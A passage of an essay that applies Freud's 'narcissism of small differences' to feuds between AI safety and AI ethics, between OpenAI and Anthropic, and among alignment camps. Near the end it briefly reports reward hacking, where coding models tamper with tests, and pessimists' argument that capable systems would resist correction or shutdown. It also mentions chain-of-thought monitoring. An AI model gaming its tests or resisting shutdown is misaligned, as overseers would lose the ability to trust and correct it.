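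An author could get the mixed label from a single stray keyword, and the two lists have similar entries, such as "transparency" in one and "AI transparency" in the other. The safety list also includes ordinary technical terms like "distributional shift", so it covers many engineers who have never thought about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and conclude that the link is fragile. In their detailed results, however, the figure is for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. This dependence on a few authors is barely unusual, because a few very productive people connect almost any research network.

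Another of their results suggests that the gap is modest. Co-authorship linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when labels were random. For pairs of ethics authors the figure was only 15.0%, so an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be linked this closely to another ethics researcher than to a safety researcher.

These figures do not measure hostility. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together either, and nobody treats that as a sign of conflict. To show that the gap is unusual, Roytburg and Miller would have needed the same figures for other neighbouring fields, which is the base rate problem again. If anything, a wide gap makes Freud's idea a worse fit, because he was describing neighbours who could not avoid each other. Bristow and colleagues say that many people in the two communities have never had a substantial exchange,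 and suggest that this is partly why they talk past one another.

### Testing the distraction charge

Whether AI safety takes attention from AI ethics depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström describes two neighbouring fields that together make up a larger one. If the larger field has a fixed budget, each gains only what the other loses, but if alarm about one draws new people and money to the larger field, the other may end up with more of both.

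He describes two early attempts to find out, both from 2023. One compared policies, web searches, social media followings and grants before and after the open letters, and found that AI ethics had probably gained. Some of its evidence pointed the other way, since most discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were about catastrophes. Interest in all AI topics was also rising after ChatGPT, so ethics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. The other was an experiment with only 82 participants, in which people became more supportive of action on bias after thinking about AI safety.

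Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about present harms, some about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

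Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment had more participants and found no such drop.

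This is good evidence against the charge as a claim about public opinion. However, Gebru and others were mostly worried about foundations, regulators and talented students, and five headlines cannot show how a foundation divides its budget. Bristow and colleagues report a feeling in AI ethics that the safety camp is better organised and better at placing its people in influential positions. That could be true even if the public has enough concern for both camps' issues.

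A writer on LessWrong was annoyed by how the study was announced, even though its result favoured his side. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he accepted the result but called it "beyond obnoxious" that Hoes had announced the finding with the words "sci-fi doom".

### Romans, rivals and accelerationists

If Aaronson's joke were accurate, each camp would dislike the other more than it dislikes the accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Nobody seems to have asked members of both camps to rate all three groups on one scale, so the evidence is anecdotal.

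Häggström sees ethics and safety as natural allies against accelerationism, but notes that people have proposed all three possible alliances of two groups against the third. Ethics and accelerationism agree in denying that AI threatens humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell argued that position against two scientists from the safety side in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist and Mitchell as an AI ethicist.

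A safety researcher joked in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that future historians will be baffled that ethicists hate safety researchers because they take them for accelerationists, accelerationists hate them because they take them for ethicists, and safety researchers would like to get on with everybody. This account flatters safety researchers, but its description of ethicists matches what Gebru and Torres wrote. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* also traces "doomers" and accelerationists to the same set of beliefs.

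The harshest critics in AI ethics see safety researchers as part of the enemy, not as people much like themselves who differ in some irritating detail. This is close to the opposite of what Freud described. If there is a narcissism of small differences here, Gebru and Torres would presumably look for it between safety researchers and accelerationists.

Horizontal hostility, the dislike of a similar group that is closer to the mainstream, fits better. AI safety has had more access to the companies and to large donors, and Aaronson's early confusion shows that outsiders mix up the two fields. Members of the less favoured field therefore have a reason to insist on the distinction, which would explain why the calls for silence come mostly from their side. Competition for money would also explain this, since a field with less of it has more reason to complain about how it is shared out, and the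 distraction charge is a complaint of that kind.

The other checks also count against Freud's explanation. Settling whether AI could escape human control would change what a great many people work on. The two fields also have too little contact for daily friction to explain much, and they sometimes cooperate. Bristow and colleagues list joint efforts such as open letters asking for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI and for legal protection for independent testers.

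### The two literatures in 2026

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways people handle the dispute. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, attend the same conferences while ignoring each other, or look for problems to work on together while being frank about what they cannot agree on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last approach. To see how much the two fields share, they compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers.

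AI safety and AI ethics overlap a fair amount. Both fields study why models are hard to interpret, why benchmarks mislead, how people misuse AI and what governance is missing. Their researchers often want the same tool for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decisions so that someone can be held to account when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. Some methods hardly cross over. Safety papers almost never involve affected people in designing a system, which is common in ethics. The ethics papers did not look into monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

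The two sets of papers have also become more alike over the years, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this convergence may only reflect researchers writing with the same AI tools. They also left out funding, lobbying and moral philosophy, and acknowledge that such outside influences may be the main cause of the open hostility.

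## Splits between AI labs and within the alignment field, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic fit Freud's idea much better than AI safety and AI ethics do, because they were once one group. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, where his team built GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. Both companies now sell chatbots and coding tools built on similar large language models, and the heads of both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also dislike each other. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian prime minister had the technology executives on stage join hands, and the two men touched elbows instead.

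### What the founders fell out over

The usual explanation for Anthropic's split from OpenAI is a disagreement over safety. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) says that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Sam Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and found a messier history. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished their article in 2026. Some of the early arguments were about substance. In 2016 Amodei and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, disagreed about whether to tell the public or the government first how fast AI was advancing. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Amodei considered this close to treason.

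Many of the later fights were about power and credit. Dario Amodei wanted to keep Brockman away from the language models, and he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were meeting Barack Obama without him. In 2020 Altman asked the executives to review each other in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power. She rebutted him point by point, and the argument grew so bad that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

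Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic* spoke to more than 150 people about the split. According to 龙玥's Chinese summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！* (2026), he found that Amodei left OpenAI mainly because he didn't trust Altman, and had begun recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed part of the history, telling Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

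Hagey and Jin report that Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge, and that Amodei later learned Altman had told those two they could fire him. Explaining this kind of distrust doesn't require a theory about small differences, because Amodei would have had the same complaint about a boss who agreed with him on everything else.

In a memo written during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei contrasted "market" companies like OpenAI with "public-good" companies that would do safety research, and proposed an ideal mix of 75% public good and 25% market. By his own account, the new company would differ from OpenAI partly in its mix of the two, which does fit Freud's idea of small differences.

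### The feud of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic bought Super Bowl ads that mocked the idea of advertising in a chatbot, which OpenAI planned to do. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". An OpenAI employee wrote that he preferred his company's "positive outlook on AI" to Anthropic's negative one, according to Fortune (2026).

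The Pentagon dispute later that month was more serious. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic was willing to do military work, but it excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

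Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal. In a message to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's public account "mendacious" and "safety theater".

OpenAI gave a very different account. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* quotes the company's claim that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

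Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* described OpenAI's conditions as "functionally identical" to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic were fighting bitterly while holding nearly the same position, as Freud's idea predicts.

However, the exact wording probably mattered. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest draft made "virtually no progress" on the company's two exceptions. On March 2 OpenAI added language to its own agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the new text rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI presented this as a clarification, but agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so a contract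 that allowed every lawful use might have permitted this kind of surveillance.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they release and guide their models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic has kept private Claude's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI's published Model Spec ranks whose instructions its models should follow first. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on explaining its reasons and on the model's own judgement. These real differences look slight to anyone who wants both companies to stop developing AI.

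Competition has also made OpenAI and Anthropic more alike. Goldman notes that OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses in 2024, and that Anthropic later revised its safety policy to say it would no longer unilaterally hold back a model only because it did not yet know how to make it safe.

### Rivals for the same money

Neither Hagey and Jin nor Goldman mentions Freud, and commercial rivalry explains much of the feud without his theory. According to *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had filed to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at each company pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic overstated its revenue by counting money it passes on to Amazon and Google. The report compares Altman and Amodei with Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, and with Bill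 Gates and Steve Jobs, who also sold similar products and disparaged each other.

Rivalry also explains why the companies talk so much about their differences. Hagey and Jin say that Anthropic's staff call its brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. This resembles horizontal hostility towards a more mainstream neighbour. But any business with a close competitor stresses their differences, because customers who see none have no reason to switch.

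It isn't clear that Altman and Amodei reserve their worst contempt for each other. Amodei compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, which insults Musk as well as Altman. And someone at the Pentagon, which has little in common with Anthropic, called Amodei a liar with a God complex.

Closeness probably made the feud more personal. The founders shared an office for years and, in some cases, a circle of friends, so they had many more chances to hurt each other than strangers would. But this contact explanation would apply equally if they had disagreed about everything.

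### Where the two companies cooperate

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together more often than a simple feud would predict. In July 2023 they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, with Google and Microsoft. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, directors briefly discussed merging the two labs under Amodei. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew (2025) reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea. In 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results. That July, researchers from both helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which argued that people can watch a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and asked developers to consider whether their training decisions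 would make that harder.

*OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (The Business Index, September 2026) reported that the three companies had been talking for weeks about safety rules. Goldman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary safety commitments.

Spolaore and Wacziarg's example of two people in a room explains this pattern better than Freud does. Two AI companies compete for customers and investors as the two people compete for the sandwich, since one gets them only if the other doesn't. Preventing a catastrophe is more like sharing the television, because both companies would suffer from a disaster or from the laws that followed it.

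A less flattering explanation, suggested by Doctorow (2026) in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, is that the American companies would love to stop fighting each other and have protection from China, and that frightening talk about AI may get them both. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that such competitive executives could manage a cartel. Either way, the companies are cooperating where they share an interest, which hasn’t required them to like each other more.

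### Working in the labs or stopping them

Some people who share Anthropic's fears think that nobody should work there. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, described the disagreement in an October 2025 LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. He divided the field into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which doesn't want to race.

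Both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they split over a new statement that month calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tegmark said he had invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it and that none had. He added that an employee of one top company would have signed but feared the professional consequences.

Several replies to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* objected to its title more than its argument. One commenter thought the distinction was real but worried that asking people to choose a side would deepen the division. Another said they disliked polarisation but also disliked "all of my loved ones being killed". The person who cross-posted the piece to the EA Forum concluded that most of EA's money and influence was in Camp A, and said they no longer thought of themselves as an effective altruist.

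The best case for Camp A in the replies is that people should try for global coordination but prepare for its failure, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. If Anthropic closed, its competitors would keep building, and there would be one fewer careful company. People inside a lab can also study the most capable models and argue against bad decisions before anyone makes them. An OpenAI employee added that a ban might drive development into secrecy, making it more dangerous.

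This is a reasonable argument, but any company in a race can make it, and it assumes that joining does not speed up the race. The history of ChatGPT suggests that a careful company can speed up a careless one without releasing anything. Anthropic trained its first chatbot in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. According to Daily Sabah, rumours of that chatbot led Altman to order a competing product at once, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

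The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) argued that the two camps need not be opponents. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. Someone can support both, and the post argued that even people with more faith in Plan 2 should put more into Plan 1, because it gets far less money. That seems right about research and lobbying, but it doesn't help a person deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic, who has to accept or decline.

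### Whether current training methods will scale

Part of the quarrel is technical. Companies train models partly by having people or other models rate their answers, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works reasonably well when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a system is much more capable than its raters, the same training might reward answers that only look good to them.

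People in the field also disagree about whether training can keep such a system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Pessimists argue that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* gave the optimists' answer that Claude already seems to understand corrigibility fairly well, so developers could train for it directly and stop increasing capabilities before it fails. Judging from the same discussion, different answers to this question lead to different plans.

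| Question | Answer that favours working in a lab | Answer that favours a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Can training keep very capable systems corrigible? | Probably, at least up to a useful level, so develop the methods and stop there | Probably not, so nobody should build such systems yet |
| Will capabilities jump suddenly? | No, so developers can find mistakes and fix them | Yes, so the next training run might be the last |
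| Could governments agree to a halt now? | Only after a frightening demonstration, so a careful lab should be in front | Possibly, if enough voters ask for it, so campaign |

On every technical question, the commenter was less than 75% confident in the pessimistic answer. People's answers to these questions do not always determine what they do. One person who replied to Tegmark had given up on the idea of building superintelligence before "someone evil" does, but still worked on aligning it because they thought the campaign for a halt would probably fail.

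Developers already see a mild version of the problem, called reward hacking, when a coding model passes its tests by tampering with them instead of fixing the program. Pessimists worry that more of the current training will make models better at getting high scores without giving them the goals their graders intended. Optimists can reply that developers have noticed the behavior early and can study it while the stakes are fairly low.

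### Elmore's objection to Freud

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. She spent years as an organiser in effective altruism and has likened it to an extended family. She broke with it because she believes effective altruists came to treat staying on good terms with the AI companies as part of AI safety. Many effective altruists see the split as a more ordinary disagreement about uncertain facts, such as how well a pause movement would work and how much safety research people can do inside a lab.

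Elmore brought up Freud's idea herself in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. When Shapira remarked that many people at the companies came from the same background as the two of them, Elmore replied that some would call such conflicts the narcissism of small differences. But she said that in some ways they are "the most real", because "you've stripped away every other disagreement you have" and only the decisive one remains.

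For Elmore, that point is who decides whether anyone builds superintelligence. She wants elected governments to decide, and she compared letting the companies decide to "a coup of everyone on Earth".

Her argument is a good alternative to Freud's. People who share most of their beliefs argue about whatever is left, and they understand it well enough to argue for a long time. Similar groups would therefore quarrel often even if nobody's self-love were involved. But the remaining disagreement may be unimportant, as when two campaigners disagree only about the name of their campaign.

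In this case the remaining disagreement is important, because Anthropic's safety researchers would resign if Elmore persuaded them, and she would have little reason to keep telling people not to join if they persuaded her. It may look small to someone who hears both sides warn about extinction, but Kolstø's point about outsiders who call a specialist's dispute "minor" also applies.

Calling the dispute narcissism also avoids the question of whether working at Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely. Even if Elmore were angry only because former friends had disappointed her, her motives would not be evidence either way.

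The same objection applies to some of what Elmore says. She suggests that people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company will win, and that technical researchers want the problem to stay technical because they enjoy it. These motives matter when deciding whom to trust, but a person with shares in Anthropic can still be right about corrigibility. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* described the resulting "sad conversations", in which one person correctly detects wishful thinking in the other, who correctly replies that it played no part in this particular argument.

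Closeness may still explain some of the anger. Elmore called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, and told Shapira that a feeling of betrayal finally drove her out of the EA and rationalist communities. People usually feel betrayed by those they were close to, which fits Gabbard's point about disappointment in people one loves.

But Elmore also has a practical reason to criticise Carlsmith and not the stranger, because shaming works best on people who already accept that the work might be dangerous. The amount of criticism is therefore weak evidence of whom she likes least. Competition contributes too, because both camps recruit from the same small circle and approach some of the same donors. As with AI ethics, nobody seems to have asked the two camps to rate both each other and the accelerationists.

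Elmore's quarrel with people who want almost exactly what she wants comes closest to Freud's pattern. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence. Elmore organised launch events for the book and was dismayed that people on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, seemed more excited by critiques of it. The site's team replied that LessWrong exists to discuss new ideas and that promoting books isn't its job. The disagreement was largely about tone and enthusiasm, but Elmore took it as a sign that many people on the site had never really been trying to save the world.
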